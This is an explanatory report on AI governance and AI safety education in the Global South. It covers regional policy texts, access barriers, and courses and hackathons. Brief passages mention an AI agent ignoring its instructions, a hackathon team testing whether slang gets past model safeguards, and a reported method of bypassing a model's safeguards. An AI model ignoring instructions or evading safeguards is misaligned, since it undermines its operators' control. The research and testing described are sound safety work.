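Session titles are only a rough guide to content. A week on disinformation could use Kenya's 2022 election as its main example, and a participant in Lagos could write a final project on Nigeria's AI bill. The organisers encourage groups to adapt the sessions to their interests.

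Deep Dive's two developers wanted the course to have a global scope. They considered using a draft curriculum from Legal Priorities, a legal research group, but decided that it would best suit lawyers in the United States. Their own course still gave comparative policy only one week in eight. They report that a pilot went well but give no figures on where its participants lived or what they did afterwards.

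Some organisers start from local questions instead. The ILINA Program has its own research agenda, and some hackathons let local groups choose the topics. Organisers could also adapt an existing course by changing a single week. The African Union's strategy lists types of law that already apply to AI, including consumer protection, competition, access to information and cybersecurity. A facilitator in Lagos could ask participants to find the Nigerian law of each type, work out who enforces it and decide whether it covers a hospital's new AI system. This exercise would require someone who knows Nigerian law, but the organisers would have to write very little new course material.

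### The Brussels effect and the argument about it

EU law features so heavily in courses partly because of the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A company that sells in Europe may find it cheaper to make one product that meets EU rules than several versions, so customers in Lima get the European version without Peru passing any law. Governments may also copy EU rules into their own legislation, as many did with the EU's data protection law.

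Companies spread one country's rules to others less reliably for AI than for most goods, because they can easily give software different settings in different countries. It is easier to see when governments copy rules. The table compares the EU's AI Act with four bills as Okolo and Raji describe them in a chapter covering events up to mid-2025.

| | Levels of risk | Other features |
|---|---|---|
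| EU AI Act | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal | |
| Chile | Unacceptable, high, limited, none | Covers systems used in Chile but run from abroad |
| Mexico | Unacceptable, high, low | Regulator must approve systems before use |
| Brazil | Excessive, high | Risk assessment before sale, with penalties |
| Nigeria | None | Requires risk assessment |

Chile's levels are almost the same as the EU's, and Brazil's and Mexico's are close. The resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters copied the EU directly, since they may also have borrowed from each other.

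A ready-made model appeals mainly because it saves work. A small ministry may have nobody who has drafted a technology law, while the EU text comes with official guidance, and there are companies that already know how to comply with it. Local firms that export to Europe have to follow it anyway.

Critics cited by Okolo and Raji reply that developing countries have different social norms, different economies and less capacity to enforce rules. Suppose, for example, that a regulator with five engineers receives 500 systems a year, and each review takes one engineer two weeks. The regulator could review about 120 systems a year, so one year's applications would take more than four years to clear. It would have to delay useful products or approve them without proper review.

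A rule like Mexico's, under which a regulator approves systems before use, requires more state capacity than the EU's AI Act. The Act lets companies check their own compliance before sale for most high-risk systems, so a regulator would have needed fewer engineers if the rule had followed it more closely. Rules can therefore fit a country poorly because of what it adds to the European model as well as what it copies.

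Starting from local ideas doesn't guarantee a better law. Kenya's 2023 bill on robotics and AI, which would set up a professional society and require licences, is very different from the EU's approach. Critics found it too narrow and hard to enforce, and worried that it would hold back innovation. Okolo and Raji fault Nigeria's bill for lacking the EU's risk levels, although they object to the pressure on countries to conform to European rules. Both views make sense if the EU text is useful for checking what a bill has missed but unsuitable for copying whole. Countries can adopt definitions and record-keeping duties at little expense, but any rule that needs inspectors should depend on how many the country can pay.

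A foreign bill cited as a model may also never become law. In 2024 the African Union named Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, alongside the EU's law, as an example of good practice to consider, but the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025.

### How three regional texts sort risks

Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America have agreed on separate regional texts on AI. None of the three is binding, and they classify risks quite differently.

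The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) groups risks by what they threaten:

- **the environment**, through energy use, water for cooling data centres and electronic waste
- **people affected by particular systems**, through bias and loss of privacy
- **the structure of society**, through lost jobs, wider gender gaps and unequal access to AI
- **African values**, through disinformation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge

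The groups aren't ranked and create no legal duties. Okolo and Raji link the attention to the environment to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it caused by foreign companies.

The strategy's first principle is "Local First", which means that AI in Africa should above all address African problems such as health care, food and water. Its safety section is mostly about what English speakers in the field would call security, such as keeping out intruders and preventing data breaches. It also covers military AI, including the danger that a system wrongly predicts a conflict and so helps to start one. Neither this section nor the list of main risks covers loss of human control over advanced AI, though the African Union calls for African-led research on long-term risks, an annual conference on AI safety and a centre of excellence.

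In its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) asks organisations to judge how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. A minimal-risk system, such as one that recommends products in an online shop, can run by itself. A medium-risk system needs a person to control or supervise it. A high-risk system, such as a tool that helps to diagnose patients, should generally only advise, and a person should decide. ASEAN warns that people may get used to clicking "approve", and accepts that human decisions are impractical in some cases, such as high-speed trading.

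The ASEAN guide is voluntary and organisations score their own risks, so a company that would lose money from a high score has a reason to choose a lower one. Unlike the EU's rules, the guide has no category of banned uses. The ASEAN Magazine advertises its appeal to companies in the title of an article, *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance*. But the guide includes a template for assessing risk and examples from six organisations, so a manager could apply it immediately, which isn't true of the African strategy. Two of the six organisations are parts of Singapore's government, and Singapore's own framework was among the models for the guide, so smaller countries may adapt rules from a richer neighbour as well as from the EU.

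Latin American and Caribbean ministers adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) at a summit in Chile. It starts from human rights and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and has no risk levels. The ministers agreed to examine whether their countries needed new laws. They prioritised monitoring AI's effects on workers, and objected to a future in which the region supplies only raw data and low-value manual labelling. They also complained that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in global talks on technology.

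The four texts differ in how they would treat a bank that wants to use AI to decide who gets a loan. The EU's AI Act generally classes this as a high-risk use and imposes legal duties. Under ASEAN's guide, the bank would estimate the harm and probably have an employee review refusals. The African strategy would help a government see that the tool could discriminate against women and widen an existing gap, but it contains no instructions for the bank. The Santiago text would treat a refusal as a question of rights, but each country would still have to write those rights into law.

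### What has happened since

The Latin American process has become the most specific. Governments met again in Montevideo in October 2024 and reaffirmed the human rights approach in the *Declaracion Montevideo* (2024). At the third summit, in Santo Domingo in June 2026, they adopted a roadmap for 2026–2027 that covers regulation, jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure, according to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). Planned results include a regional group of disinformation specialists, a guide to responding quickly to incidents, and an open online course on gender and AI.

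Almost three years after the Santiago ministers set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council, governments made the working group itself permanent. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries agreed to the new plan. Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor in Uruguay, welcomed the work on disinformation but noticed that the word "sovereignty" was missing. Gisselle Burbano of UNESCO said the best measure of success would be how many countries turn the commitments into policy, but it is too early to judge that.

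ASEAN has moved closer to the usual concerns of AI safety. ASEAN (2025) extended the guide to generative AI and listed six present risks: mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright, privacy and bias. It left AI help with weapons, loss of control and misaligned goals "for Future Consideration", although it included safety and alignment research among its nine policy areas. It reported broad agreement that the technology of January 2025 couldn't escape human control, but AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the risks it deferred may already be present.

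ASEAN leaders agreed in October 2025 to create an ASEAN AI Safety Network, according to ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding. The secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

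The African Union's strategy remains in place, with a proposed implementation period of 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, added a roadmap on regulation, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* (2025).

### Which risks should come first

All three regions have put development and present harms ahead of the severe risks that much of the AI safety field was set up to prevent. People disagree about whether this is a mistake.

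Some argue that officials in the Global South should work on severe AI risks because these risks can cross borders. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the resulting epidemic could reach Lima or Kampala, where hospitals have fewer resources to spare than those in London. They also argue that because few governments work on such dangers, each extra official who does may make more difference than one who joins a field where many already work. And if the rules for advanced AI are being settled now, countries that wait will have to accept rules chosen by others.

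In the Brookings series, Okolo objects to the narrow definition of AI safety, arguing that this agenda takes attention from people whom AI already harms. Some of these harms come from how companies build AI, including low-paid work labelling data. Others come from its use in surveillance or from systems that work badly for people missing from the training data.

*Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this view. It draws on interviews with 14 experts from ten countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia. The risks they raised fell into four groups: companies taking data without consent, loss of local control, exploitation of workers, and poor representation. The experts also understood familiar principles differently. Many saw privacy as belonging to a family or community as well as a person. Many also saw fairness as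 having access to AI at all, whereas standard fairness tests compare a system's results for different groups.

The interviews are weaker evidence about priorities. The team asked the experts to define five values (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy), but not safety. The questions about risk were open, so people could have raised loss of control, but the earlier questions may have led them to think about other topics. Only 14 of the 62 people the team identified took part, and two of the 14 worked in the United States and France.

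### What African governments say about AI risks

Iluobe and Selvan provide the most direct evidence on what governments care about. They studied 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026 from ten countries and the African Union, along with strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the union. The documents were too few and too varied to sort by topic with software, so they read each one in full and rated its tone and how much it emphasised development and safety.

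They distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power, weaker democratic control and advanced AI with goals that harm people. Development got the highest rating in all 13 countries' strategies. Safety got a low rating in six, and most of what governments wrote about it concerned proximate risks.

Nine countries appear in both sets of documents, which makes it possible to compare what governments write with what their leaders say in public.

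| | Attention to safety in strategy | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low |

Four of the nine countries pay less attention to safety in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa pays more. Ministers speaking to investors can leave out the risks, which a strategy more or less has to cover in a chapter. The gap is largest in Ethiopia, where Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

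Iluobe and Selvan argue that AI safety is more than a luxury for countries that lack electricity and clinics, since disinformation and job losses are already happening there. They suggest that governments prefer to address risks that have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. Politicians also have a personal interest in stopping deepfakes. Large technology companies may add to this imbalance in attention by influencing what governments treat as urgent.

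Two people made the ratings using their own judgement, and they did not check whether other readers would agree. They used only about three speeches or statements per government and left out some material because of language. They also thank attendees of an effective altruism conference. Effective altruists have done much to promote work on severe AI risks, so the pair may have looked for such risks more than most readers would. But they also thank Okolo for comments, which suggests that the two sides of this dispute talk to each other.

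The paper's conclusion that existing strategies seem to give structural risks no attention is too strong. Kenya's worry about large platforms, which the paper itself reports, is about concentrated power. The African Union's strategy includes the danger that foreign AI will undermine national sovereignty and democracy. African governments mostly leave out a narrower set of risks, such as advanced systems that escape human control. They do worry about who holds power over AI, as do many critics of the safety field.

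Some measures would help with both kinds of risk. A government that requires companies to report serious incidents can learn about both a biased loan system and an AI agent that ignored its instructions. Iluobe and Selvan add that disinformation weakens democratic oversight, which makes it easier for a few people to use advanced AI to gain power. A regulator that deals with disinformation is therefore also addressing structural risks.

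The two agendas compete for time in a course. Deep Dive gives a week each to AI control and warfare, but no core session has data labour or surveillance in its title. Adding a session on either would mean dropping another or assigning two to four more hours of reading. A group in Nairobi, where content moderators have sued Meta over their working conditions, might reasonably replace the week on warfare with one on data labour.

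## Time, money, travel and internet access

Even a well-designed course is useless to people who need to sleep when it meets. Availability depends on whether a person can attend and whether an organiser or company offers its programme or AI system in that person's country. Money and planning can often make attendance possible, but whether the programme or system is offered there depends on someone else's permission.

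### Finding an hour that works

Suppose an organiser in London holds a two-hour weekday session at 18:00 in winter. It starts at 15:00 in São Paulo, during the working day, at 21:00 in Nairobi, and at 02:00 the next morning in Manila. Finishing at 23:00 in Nairobi is tiring but possible, while few people with a job will keep finishing at 04:00 in Manila for long. When British clocks go forward in March, the session moves an hour earlier in the other three cities and may start to clash with work.

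BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course, has no fixed meeting time. Applicants list the hours when they are free, and BlueDot tries to place them in a suitable group of about eight others, which meets by two-hour video call. They can take the course over six weeks or in six days at five hours a day. Most employees would have to take leave for the six-day version.

Matching people this way would spare the participant in Manila the 02:00 start, but the four cities still couldn't share one weekday group. If everyone is free from 18:00 to 22:00 local time, the free hours in Manila end before those in Nairobi begin. Nairobi and London share only one hour, as do London and São Paulo. The participant in Manila would fit much better with people in Jakarta, and the one in Nairobi with people in Lagos or Cape Town.

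Members of regional groups meet fewer people from London and San Francisco, where most of the jobs are. But they can discuss neighbouring countries' laws, and they don't have to stay up all night to attend. An organiser who wants a group that mixes regions could have it meet on Saturdays.

| | Weekday, 18:00 in London | Saturday, 12:00 in London |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 15:00–17:00 | 09:00–11:00 |
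| Nairobi | 21:00–23:00 | 15:00–17:00 |
| Manila | 02:00–04:00 the next day | 20:00–22:00 |

Matching also requires enough applicants and a facilitator who are free at similar times. BlueDot promises only to do its best, and its course description doesn't include the number of applicants it fails to place. A region with few applicants could easily end up with no evening group.

### Internet access and the price of a video call

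ITU (2026) estimates that 76% of the world's people use the internet, including 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use at 36% in Africa, 70% in the Arab States, 77% in Asia-Pacific, and between 88% and 93% in Europe, the Americas and a group of former Soviet states. The figure for the Americas includes the United States and Canada, so it is a poor guide to Bolivia or Haiti.

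These averages probably exaggerate how many likely applicants are offline. Worldwide, 82% of people in cities use the internet, compared with 63% in rural areas, and young people use it more than older people. A recent law graduate in Nairobi is much more likely to be online than the average Kenyan.

Mobile coverage also doesn't guarantee a usable connection. Mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africans, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to figures from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, in Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. The reasons include expensive handsets and limited digital skills. Borrowing a relative's phone for two hours every week is harder than borrowing it to send a message.

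People who have a device also need data, and its price varies widely between countries. Research ICT Africa's *RAMP index insights* (2026) compares the cheapest one-gigabyte monthly plans in 44 African countries at the end of 2025. The last column below shows the cost of six two-hour group video calls, assuming they use one gigabyte an hour, or 12 in total. Actual use depends on picture quality, and bigger plans usually cost less per gigabyte, so many people would pay less.

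| | Price of 1 GB | Six two-hour calls |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritania | $0.51 | $6 |
| Zimbabwe | $5.10 | $61 |
| DR Congo | $10.00 | $120 |
| Seychelles | $16.72 | $201 |

Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda are among the ten cheapest countries for data, where 12 gigabytes would cost less than $19. The price of data therefore does little to explain low participation from Lagos or Accra. It is a strong explanation for low participation from Kinshasa, where the data for a free course could cost $120.

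Prices in dollars also don't account for differences in income. Data costs more in Seychelles than in DR Congo, but people in Seychelles are much richer. ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025) found that subscribers in low-income countries spend about 22 times as large a share of their income on mobile broadband as those in high-income countries. A fixed connection, which would suit long video calls better, costs more than a quarter of the average income in low-income countries. By 2026 the median price of a basic mobile plan was 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, about five times the worldwide median of 1.2%.

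Mobile broadband traffic averages 3.4 gigabytes a month per subscription in low-income countries, compared with 20 in high-income ones. At one gigabyte an hour, as assumed above, four two-hour calls would use eight gigabytes, more than twice that low-income average. ITU (2025) also found that people use less data where it costs a larger share of their income. Price may not be the only reason, since poorer countries also tend to have slower networks.

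Organisers can reduce the cost by letting people join by audio alone, though participants may find it harder to follow a discussion when they can't see the speakers. Where data is expensive, it may be better for organisers to pay for it. At the price in the table, covering 50 participants in DR Congo would cost about $6,000. This would remove a cost that people in London hardly notice, though it wouldn't help during a power cut.

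### Unpaid study and uncertain grants

Even when a course is free and data is cheap, studying takes time that people could spend earning money. Someone who could earn $4 an hour gives up $120 in pay to study for thirty hours. An employee with free evenings may lose nothing, but people who support their families often work a second job in the evenings.

Supporting parents makes a much larger difference when people go longer without pay. For example, two graduates might each earn $600 a month and spend $350 on themselves. The first saves the remaining $250, and the second sends it to their parents. After a year, the first has $3,000, enough to live on for eight months, and the second has no savings. If both leave their jobs for a fellowship and the money arrives three months late, the first can cover the $1,050 in living costs from savings. The second has to find that $1,050 and another $750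 for their parents.

The second graduate may care just as much about AI safety as the first but turn down a short contract that the first accepts. Selection panels can easily mistake this for a difference in commitment. Some of the organisers Araújo described after the FTX collapse were in the second graduate's position.

Organisers in poorer countries often can't offer certainty either, because their own funding comes late. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month programme in Cape Town, had more than 1,000 applicants for its 2026 round while it was still raising money. According to its appeal on Manifund, it had funding for six fellows and room for up to nine more. A donor had pledged $100,000 if the programme raised another $35,000, although the organisers expected the donor to drop that condition. Anyone who had to give an employer notice would have taken a risk by counting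 on one of the unfunded places.

For people in this position, the speed and reliability of a grant can matter more than its size. A $3,000 grant that arrives within a week may let someone accept a project, while a $10,000 grant that takes four months may come too late. Funders could also allow for dependants when they set stipends.

### Visas and travel

In-person events add travel costs and often require a visa. The Cape Town fellowship costs about $20,500 per fellow, including roughly $1,000 (5%) for travel and $2,000 (10%) for accommodation. The organisers describe the city as a cheaper alternative to the British and American hubs, and as an option for researchers who face restrictive visa rules.

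Visas are less predictable than fares. An applicant can pay the fee, travel to a consulate, collect bank statements and an invitation letter, and still be refused or receive the visa after the conference has ended. In 2019 Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in Vancouver. People who are refused visas miss the talks and also the kind of meetings that helped Ryan Kidd enter the field.

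Counts of visa refusals also leave out everyone who never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal or couldn't afford to lose the fee. A conference with few refusals may therefore have few applicants from the countries where visas are hardest to get.

Some conferences have met in the Global South. The International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading AI conference, was held in Kigali in 2023 and in Rio de Janeiro in 2026. Researchers in Nairobi can reach Kigali easily, but those in Lima can reach most North American cities more easily than Kigali. Rotating between regions therefore seems better than choosing one permanent Southern host.

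Total attendance can't show whether moving a conference to the Global South widened participation, because a conference in Kigali can still draw most of its attendees from California. Organisers would need to publish attendance by country for the years before and after the move, ideally with the number of people who registered but couldn't get a visa. It would also help to know who came back the following year, when the conference was held elsewhere.

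Governments have the same problem on a smaller scale. The first four summits in the international AI safety series took place in Britain, South Korea, France and India, so every delegate from Africa or Latin America had to travel to another continent. A large foreign ministry can afford the trip, but a small one may send a diplomat from the nearest embassy who has never worked on AI.

### Countries without official access to a model

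Someone with time, money and a good connection may still be unable to use a leading AI system. DR Congo, which has more than 100 million people, had no official access to Anthropic's Claude until September 2026. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how people there used foreign bank cards and VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country.

These workarounds were risky. Mbaya read Anthropic's terms to mean that anyone using a VPN from an unsupported country was breaking them and could lose their account and everything in it. Users also often needed help from a friend in another country to pay. Private users might tolerate this, but a business couldn't promise clients that its product would still work the next month, and a Congolese research group couldn't have counted on keeping access for a year-long study of Claude's answers in Lingala.

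The country's digital ministry announced the change after approaching Anthropic, and a Congolese organisation called CENSWEB had begun a public campaign a few weeks earlier. Neither the ministry nor the company explained what had led to the change. Mbaya objects mainly to this lack of explanation. Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries, but not its reasons for leaving a country out, so a government that wants access doesn't know what to fix.

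Mbaya lists several reasons that may justify the delay, including sanctions, tax registration, payment systems and the work of moderating content in a new market. Publishing the relevant ones would still help, because a ministry can change a tax rule if it knows that the rule is the obstacle. The essay relies on published terms and documents, so it doesn't show how many people lost accounts or gave up.

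Researchers with official access still have to pay. Okolo and Raji cite estimates that prominent AI models cost millions of dollars to train and that the cost will reach a billion by 2027. Most safety researchers don't need to train such a model, though, and testing an existing one is far cheaper. The Cape Town fellowship sets aside only 2% of its budget for computing, about $410 per fellow.

That is a small sum for an organisation but several months' average income in the poorest countries. The "token tax" can add to it, because models split text in low-resource languages into more tokens. A few hundred dollars of credits would therefore help an independent researcher in Niamey a lot. A local group in Bogotá has had trouble with both a lack of credits and weak internet.

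### Models for approved organisations only

In 2026 AI companies also began to restrict some of their most capable models to approved organisations. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 partners in its Project Glasswing programme access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In June it added about 150 more partners, which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

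Very few of the new partners appear to be in the Global South. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the Financial Times named 14 countries, citing one unnamed person. India is the only LMIC among the 14, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete, so there could still be a partner in Brazil or Kenya, but the missing country could just as well be the United States.

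India's share was also small. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a single-digit number of Indian organisations got access, which is at most nine of the roughly 150 newcomers, or 6%. They came from both government and business. Some weeks earlier, India's IT ministry and Nasscom, its software industry body, had held meetings to seek access. Few countries have a software industry large enough to lobby like this, so India's success is a poor guide to what Zambia could achieve.

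Project Glasswing has a reason to favour big software suppliers. It looks for organisations where a cyberattack could affect more than 100 million people, and when a supplier repairs a flaw, a hospital in Lusaka that uses the same software also benefits. But these repairs don't protect a payment system that local engineers built for one country. African researchers also get no chance to test the model themselves, and their governments have to rely on what others report about it.

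Users can also lose access to a model after its release. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied but disagreed, on the grounds that the flaws the method had exposed were minor and other public models could find them too.

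The order applied to all foreign nationals, whether they came from Germany or Ghana and whether they lived in the United States or abroad. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

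An interruption of that length would last half of a six-week course built around one of these models. Organisers outside the United States have good reason to prepare exercises that also work with an open model, which participants can download and keep. This works less well for researchers, because testing an open model may reveal little about how the more capable restricted ones behave.

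## Online courses and hackathons run with local groups

Many programmes that reach the Global South split the work between a central organisation and local groups. The central organisation supplies the curriculum, handles applications, runs the online platform and pays for any prizes. Local groups find participants and a venue, lead discussions in a language participants speak comfortably, and keep in touch with them afterwards. Programmes divide the work this way because five volunteers in Lusaka, for example, can probably find a room and a dozen interested students, but will have much more trouble writing a curriculum, building an application system and raising prize money.

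The central tasks take less work per person as a programme grows, since a curriculum takes as long to write for 50 people as for 5,000. Local work keeps growing with the number of cities and participants, because someone, usually an unpaid volunteer, has to book a room in every city and talk to each participant who wants advice.

### BlueDot's courses and the groups that borrow them

A central organisation can save time by automating course administration, as BlueDot did in 2023. At the start of that year, its staff needed five to ten minutes to move one student to a different discussion group, so 300 requests would have taken 25 to 50 hours. By the end of the year, software did this, and a team of the same size could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months.

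Local groups also run their own courses from BlueDot Impact's curricula. In early 2024, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 groups around the world were doing this, although it hadn't actively encouraged them to. The Buenos Aires hub now teaches in-person courses with BlueDot. In Vietnam, the Hanoi AI Safety Network grew from two people reading papers together into a city-wide group that met for three or four hours on Sunday afternoons. It ran BlueDot's introductory course twice and had 21 graduates by the end of its first year. It recruited from Hanoi's top technical universities, so its members may have had better prospects than most.

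BlueDot Impact has more than 10,000 alumni and reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. Across all its alumni, that would be about 2,500 people, more than twice the estimated full-time AI safety workforce in 2025. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, and the AI safety field has grown since then, but the figures are hard to reconcile unless many of these roles are outside AI safety or the 25% covers only some graduates. The figure also doesn't show how many of the people who found roles would have done so without the course, or how many of them live in the Global South.

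### Who finishes AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab, an introductory course organised by the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), leaves less of the work to local groups. ENAIS handles applications and scheduling, trains the facilitators and provides advertising templates. For the course that began in January 2026, ENAIS asked local organisers to advertise the application form and suggest facilitators, with in-person meetings as an option. It expected this to take 2 to 10 hours a week before the application deadline and at most 3 hours a week during the five-week course. An organiser who did four weeks of outreach would therefore spend 8 to 55 hours in total.

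Participants meet in groups of five to ten to discuss the AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Groups can also use the textbook without joining the European programme. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists eight-week courses by AI Safety India and AI Safety Latam. It offers certificates to people who attend at least 80% of sessions, take part in discussions and submit a project.

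AI Safety Collab reports that 54% of participants in recent cohorts completed the course. Figures from AIS Collab Germany, the programme's German branch, show that this rate depends heavily on who counts as a participant.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completed, as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |
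| Completed, as a share of those who applied | 25% | 46% |

Over the two cohorts, 55% of people who attended at least once completed the course, compared with 34% of all applicants. The 54% figure is very close to the first of these, so it probably also excludes people who never attended. Losing almost half of those who start isn't surprising for a free course taken in people's spare time. The winter 2026 edition had four weeks of discussion, down from eight in earlier editions, so people had fewer chances to drop out.

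The German organisers estimate that they and the facilitators spent 9 or 10 hours for each person who finished, or about 360 hours for the 38 people in summer 2024. Facilitators of the winter 2026 course worked for free because ENAIS couldn't afford to pay them. By contrast, BlueDot had planned in 2024 to hire teaching fellows who would each lead five to ten groups. Working unpaid is easier for a facilitator in Berlin with a comfortable salary than for one in Kigali who needs a second job.

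The evidence on what the course changed is thin. Only about nine of the 18 or so winter survey respondents, and two of the 8 or so summer ones, reportedly said that they wouldn't otherwise have got involved in AI safety.

In 2025 the programme became much more international. It received 372 applications and placed 236 people in groups, and CeSIA counts more than 30 countries among them. The German branch's report gives numbers for some of the cities:

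| City | Participants |
|---|---|
| London | 32 |
| Paris | 15 |
| Berlin | 12 |
| Moscow | 10 |
| Bengaluru | 9 |
| Abuja | 3 |
| Kigali | 2 |
| Almaty | 2 |
| Bishkek | 2 |

The last five cities are in regions Okolo includes in the Global Majority and account for 18 people, or 8% of the 234 in the report's location data. The report lists six more cities, all in Europe or North America, but doesn't give locations for the remaining 112 people. The Global Majority's share could therefore be between 8% and 56%.

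ENAIS did little outreach of its own in 2025 and relied mainly on established local groups to spread the word, so recruitment favoured places that already had a group. In principle, a student in Kinshasa could take the course as easily as one in Paris, but was much less likely to hear about it.

### A Spanish-language cohort and a Latin American network

AI Safety Collab also offered a Spanish-language cohort in February and March 2026. It met online, had one facilitator in Mexico and another in Spain, and was open to Spanish speakers of any level in any country.

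The Mexican facilitator, Angel Tenorio, also helped organise Mexico's part of a hackathon that June and belongs to the Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS). A course, an event and a network can thus depend on the same person, and all three suffer if that person moves abroad or gets a more demanding job.

LANAIS began in June 2025 to connect people working on AI safety across Latin America, who were often isolated and short of money. It also aimed to give career advice suited to the region, raise awareness of AI risks and get local groups to work together. It promised a public map of people and organisations, a collection of guides, occasional events and support for new groups. According to *LANAIS Launch Event*, from the Buenos Aires hub BAISH, LANAIS was modelled on ENAIS and 64 people attended its online launch.

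ENAIS runs a course that a new group can join within weeks, while LANAIS's founding plan was mainly about contacts and information. A shared course would probably do more for a group with no experienced members, but a directory can help someone in Quito find a mentor in Santiago who speaks Spanish and keeps similar hours.

LANAIS's *About* lists 11 people from six countries: four from Brazil, two each from Colombia and Mexico, and one each from Argentina, Chile and Ecuador. None is from Central America or the Caribbean. Several of the 11 ran local hubs in the June 2026 hackathon, and organisers across Latin America met beforehand to agree on four shared topics. LANAIS may have helped these people make contact, though in such a small field they would probably have met anyway.

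### A hackathon in 17 cities

A hackathon is a short event in which teams start and finish a project, usually over a weekend. Apart Research, a non-profit, has run more than 50 on AI safety. It uses them to find talented people and invites some to its fellowship, which supports their research for longer.

Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon ran from 19 to 21 June 2026, with support from Schmidt Sciences, a US philanthropy. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance. They could work remotely or at one of 17 hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Apart supplied the platform, judging and prizes, and local organisers did most of the rest. In *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the hub in Da Nang, Vietnam, described the aim as "bringing the Global South into AI safety", rather than bringing AI safety into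 the Global South.

The hubs varied widely in the venues and support they offered. Bogotá's organisers rented a house for three nights, while Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* invited people in New Delhi to a university campus on the Saturday. In Bolivia, *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon* advertised a shared workspace where participants could watch Apart's talks and mentoring sessions. The Vietnamese hubs offered computing credits, which Bogotá's organisers never managed to get.

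Teams could choose local problems, which is harder in a course with a fixed reading list. One Colombian team built a dataset of attacks that armed groups carried out with modified commercial drones, and another tested whether AI systems show bias in cases from the country's transitional justice process. In Mexico, a team examined whether regional slang gets past a model's safeguards.

The hackathon produced 216 reports. Apart chose six winners, having set the number for each region in advance: three from Latin America, two from Asia-Pacific and one from Africa. Colombian teams wrote 17 of the reports (8%) but took all three Latin American places. Two of those teams worked at the Bogotá hub, and the third worked remotely from Cali.

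Reserving places guaranteed Africa a winner but didn't give every region the same odds. Latin American hub cities had one winning place for every 15 reports, Asian ones had one for every 26 and African ones had one for every 32, based on the results table in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026). These odds leave out 87 reports from other places, whose regions the table doesn't give.

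### What a report cost in Bogotá and Mexico

The organisers in Bogotá and Mexico have published their costs. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint event in Mérida and Guadalajara that cost 38,728 pesos (about $2,275), or about $35 per person. The other costs below are calculated from the organisers' figures.

| | Bogotá | Mexico |
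|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Attended | 33 | 65 (3 online) |
| Reports | 11 | 19 |
| Total cost | about $3,430 | about $2,275 |
| Cost per person | $104 | $35 |
| Cost per report | $312 | $120 |
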